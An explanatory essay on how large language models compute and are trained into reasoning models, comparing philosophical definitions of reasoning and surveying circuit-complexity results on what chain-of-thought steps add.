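# How large language models might reason, and whether they meet formal criteria for autonomous reasoners

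## How a language model works and what makes it a reasoning model

Large language models are neural networks that assign a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers now also train many language models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A language model trained this way is called a reasoning model.

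Researchers disagree about whether "reasoning models" deserve the name. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) report that some researchers credit language models with human-like cognitive capacities, while others attribute the same performance to memorisation and shallow pattern matching. They disagree partly about what "reasoning" means and partly about what happens between the question and the answer. Following the second disagreement requires a rough understanding of how a language model works.

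### Text as a series of predictions

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) explains this choice with the sentence "My grandma makes the best apple pie." Splitting text into characters makes sequences very long, and this sentence alone would take 36 tokens. Splitting it into words gives only seven, but a vocabulary of whole words has to be very large and still has no entry for a new word. The usual compromise is to use common words and fragments such as "ing" and "pre" as tokens, and to keep single characters in the vocabulary so that any word can still be spelled out.

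The probability of a whole text is then a product of next-token probabilities:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". Suppose a model assigns "the" a probability of 0.05 as the first token, "cat" 0.02 after "the", and "sat" 0.1 after "the cat". The text "the cat sat" then has probability 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0001. This factorisation holds for any probability distribution over texts, so a network that supplies the factors assigns a probability to every possible text, including proofs and nonsense.

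The network is a deep probabilistic model, deep because it has many layers and probabilistic because its output is a probability distribution. It calculates this distribution without randomness, so the same text and the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) always give the same probabilities. Randomness enters afterwards, when a separate step draws a token from the distribution.

A Markov kernel is a rule that gives a probability distribution for each input. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, define it as a function from one set to the probability distributions over another. For example, four probabilities fully specify a kernel for a simple weather forecast: after a dry day, the next day is dry with probability 0.9 and wet with probability 0.1; after a wet day, it is dry with probability 0.4 and wet with probability 0.6. Applying the kernel twice,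 starting from a dry day, gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85 that the day after tomorrow is dry. An ordinary function is a Markov kernel in which each input has one outcome with probability 1.

A language model takes the text so far as input and assigns a probability to each possible next token. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats the entire text in the model's context window as its current state, so each new token moves the model to another state. With two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three tokens, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, and the model can move from "0" only to "00" or "01". Once the window is full, the oldest token drops out when a new one is added. Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny network on a string of 40 such digits and extracted the full 14-by-14 table of transition probabilities from it.

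Nobody could do this for a real model. For GPT-3 (2020), Zekri and colleagues put the number of non-zero entries at about 10⁹⁶³², while the training text had about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens. Training therefore shows the network only a tiny fraction of the table, and the network has to compute the rest. The description as a Markov chain fits every model of this type, whatever its design, so it cannot by itself distinguish a reasoner from a lookup table. Any difference would lie in how the network computes each row.

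### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run through the network's layers, and it yields the probabilities for one next token. Current language models are mostly transformers, a design whose main parts are attention and feed-forward layers. The pass begins by looking up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token and adding another vector that encodes the token's position. From then on each position in the text has a running vector, which the literature calls the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer ℓ, with some rescaling left out, as

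hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Here hₗ₋₁ is the running vector as it enters the layer, Attn is the output of attention, h′ₗ is the vector after that output is added, and MLP is the output of the feed-forward part. Because each layer only adds to the vector, the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and every component's contribution, which makes it feasible to trace a result back to particular components.

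Attention carries information from one position to another. At each position the network computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and adds up the values in those proportions. With two positions and scores of 2 and 0, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. In the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet", the coming verb must agree with "keys", four words before it. An attention head (one of several such units that run in parallel in a layer) can put most of its weight on "keys" and so carry the information that the subject is plural to "cabinet", the position where the network predicts the verb.

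The feed-forward part works on each position separately. According to Barez and colleagues, it often transforms what attention has gathered or retrieves stored facts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that, because the layers run in order, an attention head cannot use a result that another position computes only in a later layer, and the model may have to compute it again. The fixed number of layers also limits how many dependent steps fit into one pass.

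After the last layer, the network converts the final position's vector into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The intermediate numbers it computes are called activations. A model that works out intermediate steps in its activations without writing them down is doing latent reasoning.

### From probabilities to written steps

To produce text, a program draws one token from the distribution. A setting called temperature, τ, controls how likely the draw is to pick less probable tokens. In Phuong and Hutter's procedure, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, they keep those probabilities at τ = 1. At τ = 0.5 the probabilities become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at τ = 2 roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As τ approaches zero, the chance of drawing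 the most likely token approaches 1. Above zero, the draw is random, so the same model can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next.

The program then appends the new token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This loop lets the early layers use results from the late ones. Within a forward pass, information flows only from early layers to late ones. If the last few layers arrive at the intermediate result 17, the early layers of the next pass have no access to those activations. But if the model writes "17", the number enters as ordinary input and all the layers can work on it. A single token carries far less information than the vector behind it, but it is the only route from the end of the network back to its beginning. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) treats latent and written reasoning as separate subjects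 because written steps extend the computation beyond what the layers allow.

### How developers make a reasoning model

Training starts with text prediction. The network reads a passage, and for each token the training program computes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave it. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the total, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but follows instructions unreliably. The training objective shaped the network, but it does not settle what the trained network computes. Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to conclude from the objective that such a system merely predicts words. Later training also changes the objective.

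For a reasoning model, the later training is mostly reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and the training program makes the successful ones more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its procedure in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The company began with a base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. It used a template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, at temperature 1. Fixed rules rewarded a correct final answer and the required format equally.

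What counts in this method is how an attempt compares with the others on the same question. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose all 16 attempts have the right format and four have the right answer. Counting only the answer, each correct attempt scores 1 and each wrong one scores 0. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempts and lowers it for those in the wrong ones, within limits that stop the model from changing too much at once. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

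Over 10,400 training steps, this first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in passages where the model went back over its work. Guo and colleagues attribute the growing length solely to the model's own adaptation. But they also report doubling the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after step 8,200. Both length and score jumped at that point, which suggests that the higher limit caused part of the growth.

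The base model's training text included a good deal of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so the model had trained on many worked solutions before reinforcement learning began. Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds to what a model learns from predicting text.

R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the main model, DeepSeek-R1, the team first collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. More training on examples followed, then a second round of reinforcement learning for general helpfulness and harmlessness. This training affects whether the chain of thought can be treated as a record of how the model got its answer, because the accuracy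 reward depended on the final answer, no rule checked whether the steps were valid, and part of the training shaped the text to suit its readers.

DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025. In November 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared public models including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

### Reading and changing the activations

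A model's output alone often doesn't show how it reached an answer, so researchers also examine its activations. One of their two basic tools is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from the activations. In Millière and Buckner's example, a researcher takes many sentences whose subject is known to be singular or plural, records the activations at one layer, and trains the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also succeeds on sentences it has not seen, the activations at that layer contain information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

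A probe is a classifier that a researcher trains on labels the researcher supplies, so its success does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Suppose one entry in the running vector is 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, and every later layer multiplies this entry by zero. A probe could read the entry perfectly, but the entry would have no effect on any verb the model writes.

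Researchers use interventions to test whether a model uses a particular piece of information. They change the activations or the input text and observe how the output changes. In a 2022 experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, Lasri and colleagues erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, and the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. This is good evidence that the model had relied on that information. Researchers combine many such interventions to try to isolate a circuit, a part of the network that produces a given behaviour.

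Barez and colleagues note that an analysis based on interventions can also find one real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. Most current methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to analyse. This is a serious limitation for studying reasoning models, which may generate thousands of tokens before answering.

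Researchers can use these tools to study what process turns a problem into an answer. The model might use latent reasoning, written steps that later passes really use, or a shortcut, meaning a learned association that gives the right answer without the steps. The process may well differ from one problem to the next. Experiments alone cannot settle whether that process makes the system an autonomous reasoner, because the answer also depends on the definition. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021), for instance, uses "reasoner" for a machine together with an interpretation of its states as beliefs, provided those beliefs change as they should when new data arrive. Autonomy, or independence from outside control, is a separate condition, and a system could meet either condition without the other.

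## What counts as reasoning

Definitions of reasoning range from a conscious act of judgement to any computation that takes as many steps as the problem needs. The same computation in a language model could therefore count as reasoning under some definitions and not others. Philosophers often test their definitions on one small example, in which someone wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, knows that if it rained last night the streets are wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. Logicians call this form of argument, from "p" and "if p then q" to "q", modus ponens. Philosophers call the step to the conclusion an inference, and many use "inference" and "reasoning" interchangeably.

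### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian (2012) argues in *What is inference?* that the beliefs about rain could cause the belief about the streets without any inference taking place. He imagines a habitual depressive in whom the thought "I am having so much fun" regularly and directly causes the thought that there is so much suffering in the world. According to Boghossian, the man does not infer the second thought from the first, because he does not take the first to support the second. Under Boghossian's taking condition, a thinker infers only if he takes his premises to support his conclusion and draws the conclusion for that reason.

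The condition helps explain why a mathematician should be troubled to learn that her premises only make her theorem probable, while a scientist in the same position need not be. They differ in how they take their premises to bear on their conclusions. The condition also explains why an ordinary person cannot infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. The theorem follows from the axioms, but almost nobody could take them to support it without seeing the proof.

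It is harder to say what it means to take premises to support a conclusion. If it means believing that the premises justify the conclusion, then a child playing hide-and-seek needs the concepts of premise and justification to reason. If it means believing the conditional "if it rained, and if rain means wet streets, then the streets are wet", it may lead to the regress that Lewis Carroll described in 1895. Once that conditional counts as another premise, the thinker needs a further conditional to get from all the premises to the conclusion, and so on forever.

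Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, answers that the most basic takings come from intuition and can guide a person tacitly, as the rules for operating a phone guide someone who no longer thinks about them. Shea (2024), in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, replaces the belief that the conclusion follows with a feeling that it does. Wright (2012) concludes that philosophers should drop the taking condition. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, also rejects it, arguing that it cannot plausibly explain all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference.

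Boghossian's two papers contain different arguments against machine reasoning. In the earlier one, he quotes the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that robots cannot reason because they cannot ask themselves whether two propositions are consistent and let the answer guide what they believe. This claim is about what robots can do, so a robot with that ability would refute it. In the later paper, Boghossian says that epistemology is concerned with reasoning for which we can hold the reasoner responsible, and that when a machine goes wrong we blame at most its designers, builders or users. This argument rests on how people treat machines, so a discovery about a model's activations would not affect it directly. He also excludes animals, because they seem to lack the control to have done otherwise.

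*Who is a Reasoner?* questions whether responsibility requires conscious reasoning, since some theories of responsibility also cover judgements a person never consciously made. It cites a 2002 experiment in which 14-month-old infants watched an adult switch on a light panel with her head. The infants copied her if her hands had been free, but not if they had been occupied. They seem to have worked out that someone with free hands must have had a reason to use her head, though they probably could not have put this into words. The paper proposes that a reasoner is anyone whose behaviour we can represent as if it came from conscious, explicit reasoning, provided that there is a real mental transition that responds to the premises. Even this looser account presupposes attitudes such as beliefs, and Millière and Buckner report that philosophers disagree about whether language models have any.

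### Rules, content and the number of steps

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, keep the idea that inference follows rules but require neither consciousness nor taking. They define a bare inferential transition as a step from one mental state to another that meets three conditions:

- Both states are sentence-like, meaning that they consist of parts in a definite arrangement.
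- The system's architecture contains a logical rule, and the two states fit the "if" and "then" sides of that rule because of how their parts are arranged.
- No other factor is responsible for the step.

A system that follows the right rule will go from "Bertha is a brown cow" to "Bertha is a cow", and from "Rex is a small dog" to "Rex is a dog". The rule has to describe the system's transitions, but the system does not have to represent the rule, so Carroll's regress never starts. A system that always produced "the streets are wet" after "it is raining" would also follow a rule, but not a logical one, because the rule concerns only rain and streets.

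There is some evidence that people make such transitions unconsciously. In a 2012 study that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite, Reverberi and colleagues showed people "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds and then flashed "p" for 50 milliseconds, too briefly for them to notice it. This made "q" easier for them to process. Flashing "q" did not make "p" easier to process, and "p" does not follow from "if p then q" and "q". If people had merely associated "p" with "q", flashing either one should have made the other easier to process.

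On this account, a system can contain a rule but seldom follow it because of limited memory or interference from other systems. Counting correct answers is therefore a poor way to test whether the system contains the rule.

Millière and Buckner describe two less demanding approaches. One is Nicholas Shea's 2023 distinction between content-specific computations, whose validity depends on what their inputs and outputs are about, and computations that use the same procedure whatever the content. A model that has learned to write "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" is performing a content-specific computation. Modus ponens is not content-specific, because it works the same way for streets and for share prices. Shea's distinction requires neither sentence-like states nor rules of logic.

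In 2019, Cameron Buckner proposed a lower bound for inference, with animals in mind. On his view, an animal can infer by judging how similar a situation is to others, using map-like representations and rules of thumb that suit its surroundings. A language model would reach this bound only if its internal steps followed general procedures that are sensitive to structure in its vectors, rather than just replaying memorised pairs of inputs and outputs.

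Some computer scientists define reasoning by the shape of the computation. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, describe it as a search through intermediate states:

s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁)

Here x is the problem, each s is an intermediate state and each f is a step. The process halts at the first state that passes a test, H(x, sₖ) = 1. The intermediate states must determine both which step comes next and when to stop, so a procedure that always ran for exactly three steps would not qualify. For example, the instruction "if the number is even, halve it; if it is odd, triple it and add one; stop at 1" takes two steps starting from 4 (2, 1) and seven starting from 3 (10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1).

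Nwadike and colleagues distinguish reasoning from memorisation, where a model reproduces text it has seen, and from what they call comprehension, where it relies on learned associations. One benchmark question asks where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are. A model can pick "populated areas" by association alone.

This definition is lenient in some cases and strict in others. Its formal version admits the number game above, which takes a few lines of code, but arguably excludes the inference about wet streets, which has no intermediate step. Nwadike and colleagues offer it as a guide for evaluating models, where the ability to handle problems of varying length matters in practice.

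### The argument from Markov kernels

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that "reasoning" is the wrong word for what language models do. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Standard definitions describe reasoning as thinking about something logically and systematically.
2. A language model has a finite vocabulary and a context window of some maximum length L, so it is a Markov kernel whose output depends on at most the last L tokens.
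3. Training fits this kernel to the statistics of a body of text, and neither the training objective nor the architecture enforces any logic.
4. Whatever logical consistency the model shows is therefore an approximate regularity that it picked up from the data, and experiments show that it often breaks down.
5. So language models perform inference, and do not reason.

"Inference" here has its statistical meaning of generalising from sample data, which is far less than Boghossian means by the word.

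Højer proposes two measures of how closely a model's output respects logic. Write κ(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to the continuation y after the text x. The first measure, transformation invariance, requires that

V(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε_T for every t in T

T is a set of changes to the text that preserve its logic, such as replacing one term with another throughout. V is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Suppose we tell a model that all squares are rectangles and that ABCD is a square, then ask whether ABCD is a rectangle. It answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1. When we replace "square" and "rectangle" with invented words, the probabilities become 0.7 and 0.3. The distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, so ε_T is at least 0.2 for this model.

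The other measure, inferential invariance, requires that

κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ_r whenever y follows from x by the rule r

If the model gives "wet" a probability of 0.97 after the premises about rain and the words "so the streets are", then δ_r for modus ponens is at least 0.03.

Taken literally, both formulas would penalise a perfect reasoner. If a question asks who is taller and the change swaps the names Ann and Bea, the right answer changes too, so the distance between two perfectly confident, correct answers is 1. If the premises allow two different conclusions by modus ponens, the model cannot give both a probability above 0.5, so δ_r is at least 0.5 however well it reasons. Restricting the measures to yes-or-no questions would avoid both problems. Højer writes that applying the measures would only illustrate how stable the kernel is.

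A language model can correctly be described as a Markov kernel, but this does not support the conclusion, because the same description fits systems that are logical and systematic. A laptop has finite memory, so it has a finite number of states, and each state fixes the next. It is therefore a Markov kernel even when it runs a program that proves theorems by explicitly applying modus ponens, one line at a time. The description also covers brains if they have only finitely many distinguishable states.

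The argument therefore depends on the claim about training, which comes close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, mistaking a system's training objective for a full description of what it does. Natural selection shaped human brains by favouring ancestors who left more offspring, but reproduction does not describe what a brain does when it solves an equation. Højer acknowledges that attention and chains of thought make models more expressive, but his description of a language model as "nonetheless a model optimizing a loss-function" for the most likely next token does not explain how the model produces that token.

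The argument's remaining point is that nothing in the design of a language model guarantees logical consistency. This is true, and it matters to anyone who relies on a model's answers, but the definitions above do not require such a guarantee. Boghossian deliberately words his definition to allow for bad reasoning, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow for rules that a system often breaks. The experiments on inconsistency are better evidence than the Markov description, though the ones Højer cites date from 2024 and 2025, and people are often inconsistent too.

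### Simulated reasoning and human pattern matching

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, take nearly the opposite view. They understand reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and hold that it can be "purely behavioral". A reasoning model imitates a person thinking aloud, builds on what it has written and corrects some of its own mistakes. Kempt and Lavie count this imitation as a form of reasoning, much as people learn to reason by copying others before they understand the principles. They concede that this kind of reasoning is brittle, because the model lacks common sense and one wrong step can spoil everything after it.

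The case for calling this reasoning is stronger than the phrase "purely behavioral" suggests, because it relies on a claim about process, namely that the model uses its own intermediate text. If the model wrote that text and then ignored it, its behaviour would look the same, but much of the case would be lost.

Another reply to sceptics is that people match patterns too. Psychologists have long known about content effects, in which the subject matter of a logical problem affects how well people solve it. People are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion. They also find it easier to test a rule about underage drinking than a rule of the same form about letters and numbers. Millière and Buckner describe 2024 work by Lampinen and colleagues that found similar effects in language models.

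Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, extended the comparison to everyday situations. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios with two possible completions. In one scenario, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. People often chose "warmer". They did much better when told that the soup got colder and asked where it had been. Overall, people chose correctly 71% of the time. A second group of 70 people tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same items again, and even defended them, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

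Categories of problem that were hard for people also tended to be hard for gemma-4-12b, the model whose answers best matched theirs (a correlation of 0.89). Studdiford and Lupyan then found neurons in the models that responded to a scenario's specific content and others that responded to its abstract structure. When they disturbed these neurons' activity, they found that the resemblance to human answers depended mainly on the content-sensitive ones.

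This is good evidence that people's everyday judgements vary with content in ways that an abstract model of the situation would not predict. It is weaker evidence about what causes this variation in people, since nobody can intervene on human neurons in this way, and a language model might reproduce human errors because it learned from human writing. The more accurate models also answered less like people. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, well above the human participants. Pattern matching may explain why some models make the same errors as people, but it does not explain how stronger models avoid them.

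### A lookup table, a calculator and a bad syllogism

Three simple cases show where the definitions differ. The first is a lookup table that stores an answer to every question up to a certain length. It doesn't take any premises to support a conclusion, so it fails Boghossian's condition. It might contain the right conclusion for every instance of modus ponens within the length limit, but it matches each question as a whole, regardless of how the parts are arranged, so it makes no bare inferential transitions. Its entries are content-specific, and it takes one step every time. But whoever filled it in could make ε_T and δ_r as small as they liked. If behaviour alone were enough, the table would reason. Ned Block's "Blockhead", a machine of this kind, is a well-known objection to behavioural tests.

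A pocket calculator meets more of the criteria, though Boghossian excludes calculators by name. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would probably exclude them too, because the rules of arithmetic are about numbers and so are not purely logical. But a calculator adds any two numbers by the same procedure, which makes the computation non-content-specific in Shea's sense. Buckner's lower bound is harder to apply, since a calculator has general procedures but none of the flexible, similarity-based judgement he had in mind. Under Nwadike and colleagues' definition, whether a calculator reasons could depend on the operation. A calculator that works out 17 ÷ 5 by repeated subtraction goes through 12, 7 and 2 and stops because 2 is less than 5, so the intermediate results determine when it halts. If it adds numbers in a fixed number of steps, it does not reason when it adds.

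The last case is a person who accepts this argument: all mammals breathe air; whales breathe air; so whales are mammals. The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises, since lizards also breathe air and are not mammals. If she believes the conclusion because she takes the premises to support it, she is reasoning by Boghossian's standard, though badly. If she accepts it only because she already knew it, she has inferred nothing. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would not count a step that came from an association as an inference, even a faulty one. In Shea's terms, a content-specific association has interfered with a general procedure. Buckner's account could count her use of a rule of thumb, which often gives true conclusions, as reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues would ask whether she searched for a counterexample. She does badly on Højer's first measure because changing the animal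 changes her verdict.

If we denied that a model reasons whenever content sways its answer, we would have to deny that she does too. We still regard her as a reasoner because she follows the logic of other arguments. In a 2011 study that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite, people judged quickly and accurately whether simple modus ponens arguments were valid, and unbelievable conclusions hardly affected their judgments. We should make the same allowance for a model, but neither a few content-driven errors nor a few correct answers can show whether it has a general rule. For most of the definitions, researchers have to look at the process, and what they would need to find varies considerably from one definition to another.

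| Definition | What researchers would need to find in a model | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Taking condition (Boghossian) | Belief-like states for the premises and the conclusion, and a further state, possibly tacit, that treats the premises as support and so brings about the conclusion. His 2018 paper also requires that we can hold the reasoner responsible, which no internal finding would settle | The word "therefore" in a chain of thought |
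| Bare inferential transition (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum) | Sentence-like activations, and a mechanism that applies a logical rule because of how their parts are arranged | Correct answers to logic problems |
| Non-content-specific computation (Shea) | One mechanism that performs the same operation whatever the subject | A separate association for each familiar subject |
| Lower bound for inference (Buckner) | General procedures that respond to structure in the vectors and carry over to new cases | Memorised pairs of inputs and outputs |
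| Adaptive multi-step computation (Nwadike and colleagues) | Intermediate results, in activations or in text, that determine the next step and when to stop | A fixed number of steps |
| Transformation and inferential invariance (Højer) | Nothing internal, since ε_T and δ_r describe output probabilities | Small values of both, which Højer would still call inference |
| Simulated reasoning (Kempt and Lavie) | Officially nothing internal, though their argument assumes that the model uses the steps it writes | Text that looks like reasoning but has no effect on the answer |

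## How many dependent steps a model can compute

Several definitions of reasoning require a chain of intermediate results, each computed from the one before. A forward pass can compute only a limited chain, because a network with 80 layers applies the same 80 layers to every input, however many steps the problem requires. A model can compute a longer chain by writing the steps down, and since 2023 computer scientists have worked out fairly precisely how much longer.

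### Shuffling five objects

Suppose five objects stand in a row, A B C D E, and a model has to rearrange them according to a list of instructions:

1. Swap the objects in places 1 and 2.
2. Move the last object to the front.
3. Swap the objects in places 2 and 3.
4. Move the last object to the front.

Each such rearrangement is a permutation, and five objects have 120 permutations. A model that writes out its steps can produce the rows BACDE, EBACD, EABCD and DEABC. It needs only the previous row and the next instruction to produce each new row, so no step is harder than the last, and the list can be as long as the context window allows.

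A model that writes no intermediate steps has to get from the list to the final row in one forward pass. At one instruction per layer, an 80-layer network could apply only the first 80 instructions. It can handle more by combining instructions before applying them. Instructions 1 and 2 combine into a single permutation, which fills the five places with the objects from places 5, 2, 1, 3 and 4. Instructions 3 and 4 combine into another, which fills them from places 5, 1, 3, 2 and 4. The network can compute both permutations at the same time, at different positions in the text, and combine them in later layers. Four instructions then take two rounds of pairing, and 1,024 take ten. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the number of layers is fixed.

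Some problems that look just as sequential need no extra rounds. A network can add a long list of numbers modulo 7 (keeping only the remainder after division by 7) by counting how often each number occurs, because the order makes no difference. The order of permutations does matter, but for three or four objects mathematicians can still break the problem into counting problems of this kind. Nobody knows how to do this for five.

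### Circuits of fixed depth

To find out whether a cleverer method could handle lists of every length in a fixed number of layers, researchers compare transformers with circuits. A circuit is an arrangement of simple gates, each of which outputs 0 or 1. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve under three restrictions:

- Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or MAJORITY. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. All gates except NOT can take any number of inputs.
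- The number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length n, such as n³.
- The depth, which is the longest path from an input to the output, stays the same however long the input is.

In plain words, these are the problems that a great many simple units can solve side by side in a fixed number of rounds.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the proofs that a forward pass can solve only problems in this class. The usual proof builds a small circuit for each operation in a layer and then joins the circuits of all the layers. Attention averages over n positions, which requires majority gates but only a fixed depth. A fixed number of layers therefore gives a circuit of fixed depth.

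These proofs typically assume that precision, the number of bits the network uses to store each activation, grows in proportion to the logarithm of n. For a text of a million tokens, that means a small multiple of 20 bits, which is enough to record a position or to average over the whole text. Unlimited precision could make a transformer much more powerful, but most researchers regard it as unrealistic.

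Real networks store each number in a constant number of bits, typically 16 or 32. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that this confines a forward pass to AC0, a smaller class without majority gates. A network that stores numbers in steps of 1/1,024, for instance, rounds an attention weight of 1/5,000 down to zero, so it cannot average over 5,000 tokens. Composing permutations of five objects is provably outside AC0, so no network with constant precision can do it in one pass for lists of every length. This result needs no unproved assumption, but it is only weak evidence about dependent steps in particular, because such a network also fails at counting when the input is long enough.

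With logarithmic precision, the network can count, and the claim that it cannot compose every list of permutations of five objects rests on a conjecture. David Barrington showed in 1986 that composing such lists is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates take at most two inputs and whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. If circuits of fixed depth with majority gates could compose every such list, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes the claim that they differ as widely believed but unproven.

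The question was still open in August 2026, according to *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of open problems. That month, Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote that nobody had even ruled out that TC0 equals P, the class of all problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. AI systems have settled many other questions in the field since then. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *Open No More* (2026) that in October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 major open problems. In November, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. But according to *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on Fortnow's blog Computational Complexity, the proof supplies no technique for separating traditional complexity classes. TC0 and NC1 are traditional classes, so presumably nobody had proved them different by late November 2026.

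### What written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power depends on t(n), the number of steps it may write for an input of length n. One of their main results is that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²)

if we ignore logarithmic factors on the right. The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) written steps, and TIME(t(n)) is the set that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in roughly t(n) steps. With n² written steps, for example, a transformer can solve anything that a Turing machine can solve in about n² steps, and nothing that takes a Turing machine much more than n⁴.

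To prove the left-hand side, Merrill and Sabharwal designed a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, writing one token for each step. A Turing machine moves along a tape one square at a time, reading and writing symbols. The transformer has nowhere to store the tape, so each token records which symbol the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol on the current square, the transformer adds up the moves, finds the last time the machine was on that square, and reads what the machine wrote there. If the machine started on square 0 and moved right, right and left, it is now on square 1, so the transformer looks up what the machine wrote in its second step. The construction assumes logarithmic precision and idealised attention that spreads its weight equally over the best matches, and it slightly generalises the usual rescaling between layers.

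Li and colleagues proved a similar result using circuits, showing that T written steps are enough for a transformer to reproduce any circuit with T gates, even at constant precision. The transformer writes one gate's output per token and looks up that gate's inputs among the tokens it has already read or written.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve | Example |
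|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 (logarithmic precision) or AC0 (constant precision) | Adding numbers modulo 7, with logarithmic precision |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 or AC0 | Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no problem where these steps help |
| Proportional to n | Among others, every problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve in one reading of the input | Composing n permutations of five objects |
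| Proportional to n² | Among others, everything a Turing machine can solve in about n² steps | Deciding whether one-way roads lead from one town to another |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P | Deciding whether a set of simple if-then rules is consistent |

A logarithmic number of steps adds so little because a circuit can check every possible chain of thought at once. Suppose the input has 1,024 tokens and the model writes ten more, each of which is 0 or 1. It could then write only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different chains. A separate part of the circuit can test each chain by checking whether the model would have written each token after the ones before it. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs the answer that follows it. Li and colleagues used this argument to show that short chains leave a transformer inside TC0 or AC0. If the model wrote 1,024 tokens instead of ten, there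 would be 2¹⁰²⁴ possible chains, too many for any circuit of reasonable size.
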